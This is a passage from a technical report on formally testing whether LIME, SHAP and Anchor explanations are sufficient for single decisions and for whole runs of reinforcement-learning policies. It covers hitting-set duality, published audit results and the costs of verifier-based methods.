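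In Patel's experiment, one KernelSHAP explanation took roughly 2.5 seconds. At that rate, explaining every step of a 1,000-step run would take 42 minutes, and repeating each explanation five times to estimate a noise floor would take three and a half hours. Engelhardt and colleagues report that computing scores for 1,000 states took hours in the larger tasks, whereas clustering the background data took only tens of seconds. Clustering therefore saves many times more computing time than it takes if it allows a smaller background.

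KernelSHAP can be too slow to use on large inputs. Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *ADESSE*, explained the advice of agents that direct taxis around a city grid or aircraft over a forest fire. On a laptop, LIME took 7.2 seconds per step for taxis on a 10-by-10 grid and 41.2 seconds on an 80-by-80 grid. For the fire agents, it took 0.9 to 8.5 seconds. SHAP exceeded a two-minute limit for most of the models, so they used LIME as their baseline. A nine-hour taxi shift on their standard 20-by-20 grid has 54 steps, so at 10 seconds per step LIME needs nine minutes to explain the shift once.

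## Testing the explanation of a single decision

An explanation can sound reasonable and still fit the opposite decision. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation that was consistent with both a declined bank loan and an approved one. A list of top-scored features has the same defect if the policy could choose another action while all the listed features keep their values. For a single decision, a solver can often determine with one query whether the list has this defect.

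### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Let $s = (s_1, \dots, s_d)$ be the state to explain, $f$ the policy and $N$ the set of all $d$ features. The earlier definition of a sufficient set $S \subseteq N$ then becomes

$$\forall x:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = s_i\Bigr] \rightarrow f(x) = f(s).$$

Here $x$ ranges over every combination of feature values, including combinations that no run has ever produced.

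A set $C$ is contrastive if

$$\exists x:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i \notin C} x_i = s_i\Bigr] \wedge f(x) \neq f(s).$$

In other words, some input differs from the state only within $C$ and leads to another action.

Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, and the set of all features is always sufficient, so only small sufficient sets are informative. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer features. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, show the difference with a tiny neural network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1. In state (1,1,1), the first two inputs form a minimal sufficient set, but the third input alone forms the smallest one. The same distinction applies to contrastive sets.

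The definitions leave two choices to the user. The first is the range of each feature, such as the smallest and largest values a lidar reading can take. A wider range makes the test stricter because it admits more inputs that could change the action. The second is what counts as the same action. A motor command is a continuous number, and almost any change in a sensor reading will move it slightly. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) extends the definitions to numerical outputs by requiring the output to stay similar rather than identical. A pass or fail for a motor command therefore means little unless the reader knows how much change in the command was allowed.

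### The hitting-set rule

A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set.

- Suppose $S$ misses a contrastive set $C$. Some input $x$ differs from the state only within $C$ and leads to another action. Since $S$ and $C$ have no feature in common, $x$ agrees with the state on all of $S$. So the action can change while $S$ stays fixed, and $S$ is not sufficient.
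- Suppose $S$ is not sufficient. Then some input $x$ agrees with the state on $S$ but leads to another action. All the differences lie in $N \setminus S$, so $N \setminus S$ is a contrastive set, and $S$ misses it.

Every contrastive set contains a minimal one, and any set that hits the minimal one also hits the larger one. Checking the minimal contrastive sets is therefore enough.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove the stronger result that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and that the same is true with the two kinds swapped. They derive this from Reiter's 1987 theorem about diagnosing faulty systems. A complete list of either kind is therefore enough to work out the other. Bassan and Katz use another consequence, that the smallest hitting set of all the contrastive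 sets is a smallest sufficient set.

### From scores to a pass or fail

LIME and SHAP return scores, so a test first has to turn the scores into a set.

1. Rank the features by score.
2. Choose a budget $k$.
3. Take the top $k$ features as the set $S$.
4. Ask a verifier for an input that agrees with the state on $S$ but leads to another action, or check $S$ against a complete list of the minimal contrastive sets.

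The attribution passes if no such input exists or, equivalently, if $S$ hits every set on the list.

The budget largely determines how hard the test is, since no ranking can pass if the budget is too small and all of them pass if it covers every feature. A fair choice is the size of a known minimal sufficient set, because at least one selection of that many features would pass. A standard procedure finds a minimal set with one query per feature. It starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time, fixing a feature again if freeing it would let the action change. Finding a smallest sufficient set is harder in the worst case.

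Instead of choosing a budget, one can also search for the smallest budget at which a ranking passes. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so an attribution that passes with $k$ features also passes with $k + 1$. This allows a binary search, which takes at most five queries for the 27 features of the simulated robot Ant. Comparing the smallest passing budget with the size of a smallest sufficient set shows how many unnecessary features the ranking placed too high.

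### The two-step example, one step at a time

The policy in the two-step example chooses GO when $x_1 = 1$ and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. In state (1,1,1), changing $x_1$ to 0 changes the decision to STOP. Changing only one of the sensors $x_2$ and $x_3$ leaves it at GO, because the other still reports a clear path, but changing both leads to STOP. In state (1,0,1), $x_2$ is already 0, so changing $x_3$ alone leads to STOP.

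| | Step 1, state (1,1,1) | Step 2, state (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal contrastive sets | {$x_1$}, {$x_2, x_3$} | {$x_1$}, {$x_3$} |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {$x_1, x_2$}, {$x_1, x_3$} | {$x_1, x_3$} |
| Top feature alone | {$x_1$} fails | {$x_1$} fails |
| Top two features | pass | pass |

So $x_1 = 1$ alone does not force GO at either step, but the top two features together do. At step 1, $x_2$ and $x_3$ tie for second place, and the attribution passes whichever one is used. At step 2, the top two are $x_1$ and $x_3$, which form the only minimal sufficient set.

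A set $S$ is sufficient exactly when $v(S) = 1$, using the coalition values computed earlier with all eight states equally likely. The value of {$x_1$} is only 3/4 at both steps, because one of the four settings of the sensors leads to STOP.

The result can depend on whether features are ranked by signed or absolute score. When the background data came only from runs with the switch ($x_1$) on, the scores at step 2 were 0 for $x_1$, −3/24 for $x_2$ and 9/24 for $x_3$. The top two by signed score are $x_3$ and $x_1$, which pass. The top two by absolute score are $x_3$ and $x_2$, which fail because they leave the switch free to vary. The ranking rule should therefore be chosen before the test.

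### Average loss and worst-case loss

For linear models, there is a score whose top features always pass. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) consider classifiers that add up one contribution per feature and choose one class if the sum is positive and the other otherwise. They define a feature's worst-case loss as its current contribution minus the lowest contribution it could make. They then take features in order of decreasing loss until the rest, even at their worst, can no longer change the class. They prove that this gives a smallest sufficient set.

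SHAP with independent features compares a contribution with its average instead of its minimum, so it can rank features differently even in a linear model. Suppose a controller adds two contributions and chooses GO if the sum is positive.

| Feature | Current contribution | Average | Lowest | SHAP score for the sum | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −6 | 1 | 8 |

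The current sum is 5. If only A stays fixed, B can fall to −6 and bring the sum to −3, so A is not sufficient. If only B stays fixed, the sum cannot fall below 1, so B is sufficient. SHAP ranks A first, so it fails when only one feature can be fixed. It gives B a small score because B rarely makes much difference, but a guarantee must also cover the rare cases when it does.

### Asking a verifier

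For neural networks, step 4 needs a verifier. Bassan and Katz describe a verification query as a condition on the inputs, a network and a condition on the outputs. To test $S$, the input condition fixes the features in $S$ at their actual values, and the output condition requires a different action. If the verifier returns SAT, it also returns an input that meets both conditions as a counterexample, and the attribution fails. UNSAT is a proof that no such input exists, so the attribution passes.

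Answering such queries is NP-complete for neural networks, so a verifier may run out of time and leave the test inconclusive. Bassan and Katz tried to find minimal sufficient sets for a network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and has only two hidden layers, with 30 and 10 neurons. They picked images whose top two classes had nearly equal scores, and their method finished within an hour for 16% of them. With a network of the same size that classifies pictures of clothing, it finished for every image, in 141 seconds on average. Finding a minimal set can take hundreds of queries, so testing one attribution with one query needs much less computation. But a small budget leaves most features free, so the verifier has more inputs to search.

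### Checking against a list

The alternative is to list the minimal contrastive sets first. This takes more work at the start, but anyone can then test LIME and SHAP with any number of budgets on the same decision by comparing sets.

In a 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues measured how long it takes to list all minimal sufficient and contrastive sets for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Across six datasets, listing the sets for one decision took between 0.1 and 17 seconds on average, and the slowest decision took 193 seconds. The average number of minimal contrastive sets ranged from 2 to 67. Listing the sets is harder for neural networks, and the number of contrastive sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, so Bassan and Katz look only for contrastive sets with one or two features.

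If the list of contrastive sets is incomplete, a set of features can wrongly pass by hitting everything on the list while missing a contrastive set that nobody found. At step 1 of the example, the top feature alone would pass if the list contained only {$x_1$}, although the policy chooses STOP when both sensors read 0. A fail is still reliable, because missing one genuine contrastive set is enough to show that a set of features is not sufficient.

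The shortest useful list for checking an attribution contains every feature that can change the decision on its own. A sufficient set must include at least one feature from each contrastive set, so if {$i$} is contrastive, every sufficient set contains $i$. If an attribution leaves $i$ out of its top $k$ features, those features are not sufficient, and no further checks are needed. Finding all such features takes one verifier query per feature, and Bassan and Katz report that verifiers answer these queries quickly because the other features are fixed. If a feature has only a few possible values, the policy can be run on each of them without a verifier. In GridWorld, a coordinate has nine other values, so nine runs show whether changing it alone can change the decision.

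These features also show when the budget is too small. If four features can each change the action alone, every attribution fails with a budget of three, however well it ranks the features. Contrastive pairs raise this minimum budget further. Bassan and Katz count the features that change the action alone, then add the size of the smallest set that includes at least one feature from every contrastive pair made up of other features. At step 1 of the example this gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is the actual size of a smallest sufficient set.

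SHAP gives high scores to many features from small contrastive sets. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. In one example, changing a single pixel near the edge of the image often changed the model's answer, and SHAP gave high scores to many of these pixels. The generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, and the model had learned to detect them. Over 100 images, 40% of SHAP's top pixels occurred in the 100 smallest contrastive sets, compared with about 8% of pixels chosen at random. Even with a good overlap, however, an explanation fails the test if it misses a single contrastive set.

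### Audits of LIME and Anchor

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) ran the first audit of this kind in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They trained boosted trees, with 50 trees per class, on five datasets about income, loans, credit risk and reoffending. They explained every distinct instance with LIME and Anchor, a successor to LIME by the same developers. Anchor returns a set of features instead of scores, and is designed to find a set that almost always preserves the prediction when held fixed.

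To turn LIME's output into a set, Ignatiev and colleagues computed a minimal sufficient set for each instance and had LIME return the same number of features. They then checked each explanation with a single solver query. If the solver found a counterexample, the explanation failed, and they called it optimistic.

| Dataset | Features | Instances | LIME optimistic | Anchor optimistic | Mean size, Anchor | Mean size, smallest sufficient set |
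|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 12 | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Lending | 9 | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 11 | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| German (credit) | 21 | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

LIME failed in 24.0% to 94.1% of instances and Anchor in 3.0% to 99.7%, but probably for different reasons. LIME could always use enough features to pass, so its failures come from choosing the wrong ones. Anchor chose its own set sizes, and in four of the datasets its sets were on average more than one feature smaller than the smallest sufficient sets. On the German credit data, it used about two features where six were necessary. Many of those explanations had too few features to pass, whichever ones Anchor chose.

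The lending data was much easier for both methods. The smallest sufficient sets averaged 1.4 features, so finding the one feature that decided the outcome was often enough. A high pass rate there is weak evidence that a method will work on a model whose decisions depend on six features together.

Some of the LIME explanations that passed included features that were not needed. On the German data, 14.7% of LIME's explanations passed, but only 0.1% both passed and were minimal.

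The same paper gives an example of a failed explanation, using a toy model that sorts animals into classes. The model labels a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. But a toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, and the model labels it an amphibian. The model doesn't use hair or teeth to make its decision. A correct explanation is that the pit viper has a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs.

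For these models, the checks took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds per instance on average, which was less than LIME's running time on four of the five datasets.

### How common are the counterexamples?

A fail means only that at least one counterexample exists. The action could change for just one of billions of inputs or for a third of them, and a user would probably care about the difference. Defenders of LIME and Anchor can also point out that their explanations describe the model's behaviour near one input and were never meant to hold everywhere.

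*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) addressed both points. It measured the precision of Anchor's explanations, which is the share of inputs matching an explanation that get the same prediction as the input being explained. If all inputs count equally, this precision equals $v(S)$ in the two-step example. The models were binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, so a logical formula can represent the whole network. A program for approximate model counting then estimated how many inputs satisfied the formula.

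They did this for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. Anchor reported a precision of about 0.99 on all three. The precision found by counting was lower by an average of 0.34 on the income data, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.13 on lending. On the income data, the prediction changed for roughly a third of the inputs that matched the explanation. Part of the gap may come from weighting, because the count treats all combinations equally while Anchor estimates precision from samples it draws.

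Narodytska and colleagues then counted only nearby inputs, those that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the explanation. The gaps shrank to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08. Distant inputs therefore account for a good part of the error on the income data but little of it on the recidivism data, where Anchor's figure was still far too high for nearby inputs.

In more recent audits, methods without proofs also often failed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tested Anchor and SIS, which both look for sufficient sets by sampling, on neural networks. Both were faster than a method with proofs, but at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient.

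Other studies compare features without testing sufficiency, and their results are harder to interpret. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared SHAP and LIME rankings with minimal sufficient sets on network intrusion data. Rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking and equals 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.39 for SHAP and 0.37 for LIME. But a decision can have many minimal sufficient sets. At step 1 of the example, an attribution to $x_1$ and $x_3$ is as correct as one to $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it would score lower if compared only with the set containing $x_1$ and $x_2$.

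Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this problem by listing the minimal sufficient sets and counting how often each feature occurs in them. On two datasets, the explanations from Anchor and SHAP usually included some of the most common features, but in more than 2,000 instances Anchor's explanation contained none of them.

*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) calculates separate necessity and sufficiency scores for each of the top three features in a LIME or SHAP ranking. It proposes that the top feature in an ideal explanation should be both the most necessary and the most sufficient. These scores can reveal a badly ordered list, but they don't show whether the top features are sufficient together. At step 1 of the example, no single feature forces GO, but either of two pairs does.

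### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to all these tests is that they allow impossible inputs. A counterexample might describe a married person who has never had a spouse, or a robot with a wall on its left that no other sensor detects. If an explanation fails only on such inputs, it could still be reliable in practice.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested how much of the failure rate this accounts for. They express background knowledge as a constraint $\varphi(x)$, which is true for inputs that can occur. A set $S$ is then sufficient if

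$$\forall x:\ \Bigl[\varphi(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = s_i\Bigr] \rightarrow f(x) = f(s),$$

and a set $C$ is contrastive only if some input that satisfies $\varphi$ differs from the state within $C$ and changes the output. The proof of the hitting-set rule works as before, with $x$ restricted to admissible inputs, and Yu and colleagues show that the duality also survives.

A constraint can only remove counterexamples, so sufficient sets remain sufficient, and some may now be able to lose features. Every minimal contrastive set under the constraint contains one that was minimal without it, so contrastive sets tend to grow. If the sensors in the two-step example could never both read 0, {$x_1$} would be the only minimal contrastive set at both steps, and the top feature alone would pass the test.

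Yu and colleagues give an example with an income model and a man who is separated and whose relationship is recorded as "not in family". Changing only his marital status to married would change the prediction, but their background rule allows only "separated" for men with that relationship entry. A contrastive explanation that follows the rule therefore has to change both marital status and relationship. The rule also shrinks the minimal sufficient set from marital status, relationship and sex to just relationship and sex.

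They automatically extracted such rules from 62 versions of 24 public datasets, requiring each rule to hold for all of the training data. They applied the rules to three types of model: decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees and binarized neural networks. For LIME and SHAP, they tested the set of all features whose scores supported the decision. The table gives the average percentage of explanations that were sufficient.

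| Method | Decision lists, no rules | Decision lists, rules | Boosted trees, no rules | Boosted trees, rules | Neural networks, no rules | Neural networks, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 | 31.1 | 38.3 | 60.6 | 8.2 | 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 | 91.7 | 72.9 | 93.8 | 58.9 | 95.0 |
| Anchor | 24.0 | 73.9 | 13.9 | 73.0 | 6.6 | 70.1 |

The objection is largely right for SHAP. On neural networks, its failure rate fell from 41% to 5% once impossible combinations no longer counted. The objection is only partly right for LIME, which still failed more than half the time on decision lists and neural networks.

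SHAP's high pass rates also depend on letting its explanations include many features. Taking every feature with a supporting score can produce a large set, and Yu and colleagues found that most of the explanations that passed were much larger than necessary. The 2019 audit limited LIME to the number of features in a minimal set, so its percentages are not comparable with these. The table also does not show that SHAP's top two or three features alone would pass.

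Impossible inputs also affect evaluations that don't involve proofs. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared standard LIME with a version that accounts for network protocol rules. It measured faithfulness with a correlation based on replacing features with their mean values. The correlation changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons, including all four with deep neural networks. For those networks, LIME's average fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. The variant changed both how LIME sampled inputs and how it repaired invalid ones, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

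### When constraints hide a real failure

Constraints can also let an explanation pass the test for the wrong reason. Yu and colleagues describe a model with three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, that outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. In state (1,1,0), the output is 1 because of $a$ and $b$. If a constraint says that $a$ and $b$ are both 1 whenever $c$ is 0, then {$c$} is sufficient, because knowing that $c$ is 0 reveals the other two values, even though $c = 0$ counts against an output of 1. So $c$ gets credit for information that the model gets from $a$ and $b$, much as on-manifold removal can give a high score to a feature that the model ignores.

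Rules learned from data may also exclude combinations that are possible but missing from the data. On held-out data, the average rule was correct for over 99% of instances. But each dataset had nearly 2,000 rules on average, and an admissible instance must satisfy all of them, so together they could exclude many real cases. The solver never considers these cases, so it may miss a counterexample, and the explanation may pass the test when it should fail.

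This could easily happen with a controller. If every recorded run has the switch on, rule extraction would produce the rule $x_1 = 1$. At step 1 of the two-step example, {$x_2$} would then be sufficient, and an explanation could pass the test without mentioning the switch that stops the robot. Yu and colleagues' method can reduce this risk by identifying a minimal group of rules that a sufficient set depends on, so that a person can check whether those rules are true.

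Constraints derived from how a system works are safer than constraints learned from recorded runs. For example, the geometry of a robot's sensors limits which readings can occur together, and the transition relation limits which readings can follow the previous ones.

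## Testing the explanation of a whole run

In the two-step example, the top two features at each step force GO at that step. Joining the two lists gives four features that force both actions, but the starting values of the switch $x_1$ and the sensor $x_2$ are enough. If $x_1$ is on and $x_2$ reads 1 at the start, the policy chooses GO. The switch then stays on, the 1 moves from $x_2$ to $x_3$, and the policy chooses GO again. Bassan and colleagues extended the test for single decisions to whole runs to account for this kind of carry-over.

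### Sufficient and contrastive sets over a run

Let the run have states $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and let $T(y, a, y')$ mean that state $y'$ can follow state $y$ after action $a$. A candidate explanation is a list $S = (S_1, \dots, S_k)$ with one set of features for each step, some of which may be empty. It is sufficient if

$$\forall y_1, \dots, y_k:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{t=1}^{k-1} T(y_t, f(y_t), y_{t+1}) \wedge \bigwedge_{t=1}^{k} \bigwedge_{i \in S_t} y_{t,i} = s_{t,i}\Bigr] \rightarrow \bigwedge_{t=1}^{k} f(y_t) = a_t.$$

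Here $y_{t,i}$ is the value of feature $i$ at step $t$. The formula covers every sequence of states that the transition relation allows and that agrees with the real run on the chosen features. In all of them, the policy $f$ has to choose the same $k$ actions.

A list $C = (C_1, \dots, C_k)$ is contrastive if some allowed sequence differs from the run only within $C$ and changes at least one action:

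$$\exists y_1, \dots, y_k:\ \bigwedge_{t=1}^{k-1} T(y_t, f(y_t), y_{t+1}) \wedge \bigwedge_{t=1}^{k} \bigwedge_{i \notin C_t} y_{t,i} = s_{t,i} \wedge \bigvee_{t=1}^{k} f(y_t) \neq a_t.$$

The transition relation removes impossible counterexamples, as the background rules of Yu and colleagues did for single decisions.

The hitting-set rule also holds for a whole run if the same feature at two different steps counts as two elements. A run of $k$ steps with $d$ features then has $kd$ elements, and a smallest sufficient set is one with the fewest elements across all steps. The proof is the same as for one step.

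### Which states count for each action

The formula for sufficiency considers all $k$ states together, so fixing a feature at a late step also restricts the earlier states. In the example, the switch never changes, so fixing $x_1$ at 1 in step 2 means that it was also 1 in step 1. The reading at step 2 would then help to guarantee the action at step 1, which the policy took before that reading existed.

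The lemmas behind the faster methods below need a stricter definition, in which features from an action's own step or earlier have to guarantee it. For every step $t$,

$$\forall y_1, \dots, y_t:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{u<t} T(y_u, f(y_u), y_{u+1}) \wedge \bigwedge_{u \le t} \bigwedge_{i \in S_u} y_{u,i} = s_{u,i}\Bigr] \rightarrow f(y_t) = a_t.$$

If everything in both steps is fixed except $x_1$ at step 1, both actions are still guaranteed under the literal formula. But the lemma for the incremental search reduces this case to whether $x_2$ and $x_3$ at step 1 force the first action. They don't, because the policy stops whenever $x_1$ is 0. The lemma is correct only under the stricter definition.

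Any set that passes the strict test also passes the literal one, but some sets pass only the literal one. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_3$ at step 2 guarantee both actions under the literal test, although neither reading was available at step 1. This report uses the strict definition from here on unless otherwise stated.

### The two-step example as one run

The run (1,1,1), (1,0,1) has three minimal contrastive sets.

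- {$x_1$ at 1}: with the switch off, the policy stops at step 1.
- {$x_2$ at 1, $x_3$ at 1}: with both sensors at 0, the policy stops at step 1.
- {$x_2$ at 1, $x_3$ at 2}: if $x_2$ reads 0 at step 1, the policy still chooses GO because of $x_3$. The 0 then moves to $x_3$, and since $x_2$ also reads 0 at step 2, the policy stops there.

Every sufficient set must include $x_1$ at step 1. The other two contrastive sets both contain $x_2$ at step 1, so {$x_1$ at 1, $x_2$ at 1} is sufficient, and it is the only sufficient set with two elements. The only other minimal sufficient set is {$x_1$ at 1, $x_3$ at 1, $x_3$ at 2}.

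The Shapley scores computed earlier rank the six elements in a different order. The switch at step 1 is first with 11/24, and the switch at step 2 is second with 10/24. Next is $x_3$ at step 2 with 7/24, followed by $x_2$ and $x_3$ at step 1, tied at 2/24 each.

| Budget | Element added | Contrastive sets missed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ at 1 | {$x_2$ at 1, $x_3$ at 1}, {$x_2$ at 1, $x_3$ at 2} | fail |
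| 2 | $x_1$ at 2 | {$x_2$ at 1, $x_3$ at 1}, {$x_2$ at 1, $x_3$ at 2} | fail |
| 3 | $x_3$ at 2 | {$x_2$ at 1, $x_3$ at 1} | fail |
| 4 | $x_2$ at 1 or $x_3$ at 1 | none | pass |

A budget of two is fair because a sufficient set of that size exists, but the top two elements aren't sufficient. Both are the same switch, $x_1$, at steps 1 and 2. Once $x_1$ is fixed at step 1, it can't change, so fixing it again at step 2 adds nothing. The scores at step 2 don't reflect this because they were calculated as if the switch could have been off.

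The top two also fail under the literal definition. The states (1,0,1) and (1,0,0) form an allowed sequence that keeps the switch on throughout, and the policy stops at the second state. The top three would pass under this definition, because fixing $x_3$ at step 2 also forces $x_2$ to be 1 at step 1.

Passing with four elements depends on ranking them by signed score. If they are ranked by absolute score, $x_2$ at step 2 joins the tie for fourth place with 2/24, and a set that includes it instead of a sensor at step 1 fails.

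Skipping the repeated switch would not fully repair the ranking, because the top two would then be $x_1$ at step 1 and $x_3$ at step 2, which still fail. The ranking also underrates $x_2$ at step 1, whose score of 2/24 covers only its effect on the first action. Its value moves to $x_3$, where it scores another 7/24. If we add up the scores of each value as it moves through the run, the switch gets 21/24 and the initial reading of $x_2$ gets 9/24. These top two form the smallest sufficient set. Adding up the scores works here because the transition relation copies values exactly, but it is not guaranteed to work for other policies.

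### One large query

Bassan and colleagues describe four methods, and the most direct treats the whole run as a single decision. This method makes $k$ copies of the network, one for each step, and adds the transition relation as constraints that link the inputs of neighbouring copies. To test a set $S$, the verifier looks for inputs that agree with the run on $S$ and change the action in at least one copy. If it proves that none exist, $S$ is sufficient.

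Any existing procedure for single decisions then works on the enlarged network. Finding a minimal set takes one query per element. A 14-step run in GridWorld, with eight features per state, has 112 elements, so it needs 112 queries, each on 14 copies of the network.

Every query takes all the carry-over into account, but the query is large. Because verifying neural networks is NP-complete, the time per query can grow exponentially with the number of copies of the network. Finding a smallest set can also take exponentially many queries.

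### Separate explanations joined together

The fastest method finds a sufficient set of features for each step separately, ignoring the transition relation, and joins the results. The joined set is always sufficient because each step's set guarantees that step's action for any values of the other features, including values that the transition relation rules out.

The joined set is seldom minimal. In the example, the procedure might find {$x_1$, $x_2$} for step 1 and {$x_1$, $x_3$} for step 2. Each is as small as possible for its step, but the joined set has four elements, and the two from step 2 are unnecessary. If a feature such as a target's position never changes and matters at every step, the joined set includes a new copy of it for each step.

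### Incremental search

The incremental search works forwards through the run and uses the transition relation without copying the network.

1. Fix all the features at all steps.
2. Free the features of step 1 one at a time. Keep a feature free if the others at step 1 still force $a_1$, and fix it again if they don't.
3. Move to step 2 and do the same, asking whether the features still fixed at steps 1 and 2 force $a_2$.
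4. Continue to step $k$.

The search only needs to check one action at a time. At step $i$, all the later states are completely fixed, so the later actions can't change unless $a_i$ changes. The features kept at the earlier steps already guarantee the earlier actions. The query can therefore use the known actions $a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}$ in the transition relation and include the network only once, for step $i$. It still has to include the inputs of the earlier steps and the transitions between them.

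The result is minimal but depends on the order in which the search frees features. Suppose it tries $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in that order. At step 1, it has to keep $x_1$. It can free $x_2$ because $x_3$ is still 1, but then it has to keep $x_3$. At step 2, it can free $x_1$ because the switch can't change, and it can free $x_2$ as long as $x_3$ stays fixed. It has to keep $x_3$ because its value comes from $x_2$ at step 1, which is now free. The result has three elements. If the search had tried $x_3$ before $x_2$ at step 1, it would have kept $x_1$ and $x_2$ at that step and nothing at step 2.

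An attribution can help choose this order. For single decisions, Bassan and Katz rank the features with a heuristic method and try to free the lowest-ranked ones first, since the decision is less likely to depend on them. The verifier still checks each removal, so a poor ranking makes the set larger but not incorrect. In the example, the Shapley scores of $x_2$ and $x_3$ at step 1 are equal, so they don't help choose between the two features.

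Bassan and Katz use small contrastive sets to compute a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation. For this run the bound is 2, so an explanation of size 3 is at most 1.5 times as large as the smallest one.

To guarantee finding a smallest set, the incremental search has to try every sufficient choice at step 1, then every sufficient choice at step 2 for each of those, and so on. The two-step example already has 20 combinations. With eight features, each step can have up to 256 choices, and these multiply across steps.

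The same idea reduces the computation needed to test a given attribution. The test checks whether the attribution's features at step 1 force $a_1$, then whether its features at steps 1 and 2 force $a_2$, and so on, using the known earlier actions each time. This takes at most $k$ queries, each with one copy of the network, and the test can stop at the first failure.

### Reverse enumeration of contrastive sets

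The last method lists the contrastive sets and computes their smallest hitting set. Neural networks are often sensitive to small changes in their input, so many contrastive sets are small, and verifiers can find these quickly.

Bassan and colleagues prove three facts about a minimal contrastive set that narrow the search. Let $i$ be the first step whose action the set can change.

- The set includes at least one feature from step $i$. Otherwise the state at step $i$ would be the real one, and the policy would choose $a_i$.
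- It includes nothing from later steps, since the action has already changed.
- It has no gaps. If it includes features from an earlier step, it includes some from every step between that one and $i$. A completely fixed state in between would cut the connection, because each state depends only on the one before it.

The search therefore starts with sets that change an action in one step when the transition relation is ignored. It then works backwards to check whether the earlier steps allow the change. There are three possible outcomes.

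An independent contrastive set can exist even if the previous state stays the same. Suppose the example continues to a third state, (1,1,0), where the policy again chooses GO. Changing $x_2$ to 0 there makes the policy stop. Since $x_2$ can take either value after any state, {$x_2$ at 3} is contrastive for the whole run.

A dependent contrastive set is possible only if earlier features change too. At step 2, changing $x_3$ to 0 makes the policy stop, but $x_3$ gets its value from $x_2$ at step 1. Changing $x_3$ therefore requires changing $x_2$, which gives the set {$x_2$ at 1, $x_3$ at 2}. In a longer run, the search would next check whether this pair depends on an even earlier step.

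A contrastive set is spurious if nothing that happens earlier could make it possible. For example, if the sensors could never both read 0 after a move, changing $x_3$ alone at step 2 would be impossible, so the search would discard it.

The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the length of the run, because each dependent set starts a new search one step earlier, but in practice the growth depends on how far back the dependence reaches. The search also skips any candidate that contains a contrastive set it has already found. In the example, {$x_1$ at 1} is on the list from the start, so the search can skip every chain that leads from the switch at a later step back to step 1.

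However, the algorithm printed by Bassan and colleagues can miss contrastive sets. For example, a controller might stop if either of two sensors reads 0, while a transition rule makes the sensors always agree. Each sensor alone is contrastive when the rule is ignored, but under the rule neither can change without the other, so the search discards each one as spurious. It then never tests the pair, because it skips larger sets that contain a smaller one it found for the same step. It therefore misses the pair, even though both sensors can drop to 0 together and make the controller stop.

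The rules in GridWorld and TurtleBot don't link sensors in this way, but GridWorld has a related problem. Its obstacle sensors read 0, ½ or 1, and the reading in the direction of movement can rise by at most ½ per step. A sensor that reads 0 might change the action by itself only if it jumped to 1, which is impossible. A rise to ½ could still change the action if another sensor changed too, and the search could miss that pair. The smallest hitting set would then be too small and might not be sufficient. Running the stepwise test on the finished set would show whether it is.

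### Costs on GridWorld and TurtleBot

Bassan and colleagues compared the methods on 100 runs of GridWorld, with 6 to 14 steps, and 100 runs of TurtleBot, with 6 to 8 steps. They also explained the beginning of each run (its first step, its first two steps and so on), which gave 931 runs for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot. The policies were small networks, with two layers of 8 neurons for GridWorld and two layers of 32 for TurtleBot. They used Marabou as the verifier and allowed each search up to three hours per step of the run.

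The table gives average times in seconds, the average number of elements in the set, and the percentage of runs solved in time.

| Goal and method | GridWorld: time | Size | Solved | TurtleBot: time | Size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal set: one large query | 304 | 33 | 98% | 1,084 | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal set: separate, then joined | 1 | 34 | 99.9% | 1 | 24 | 100% |
| Minimal set: incremental | 1 | 18 | 99.7% | 764 | 6 | 97.1% |
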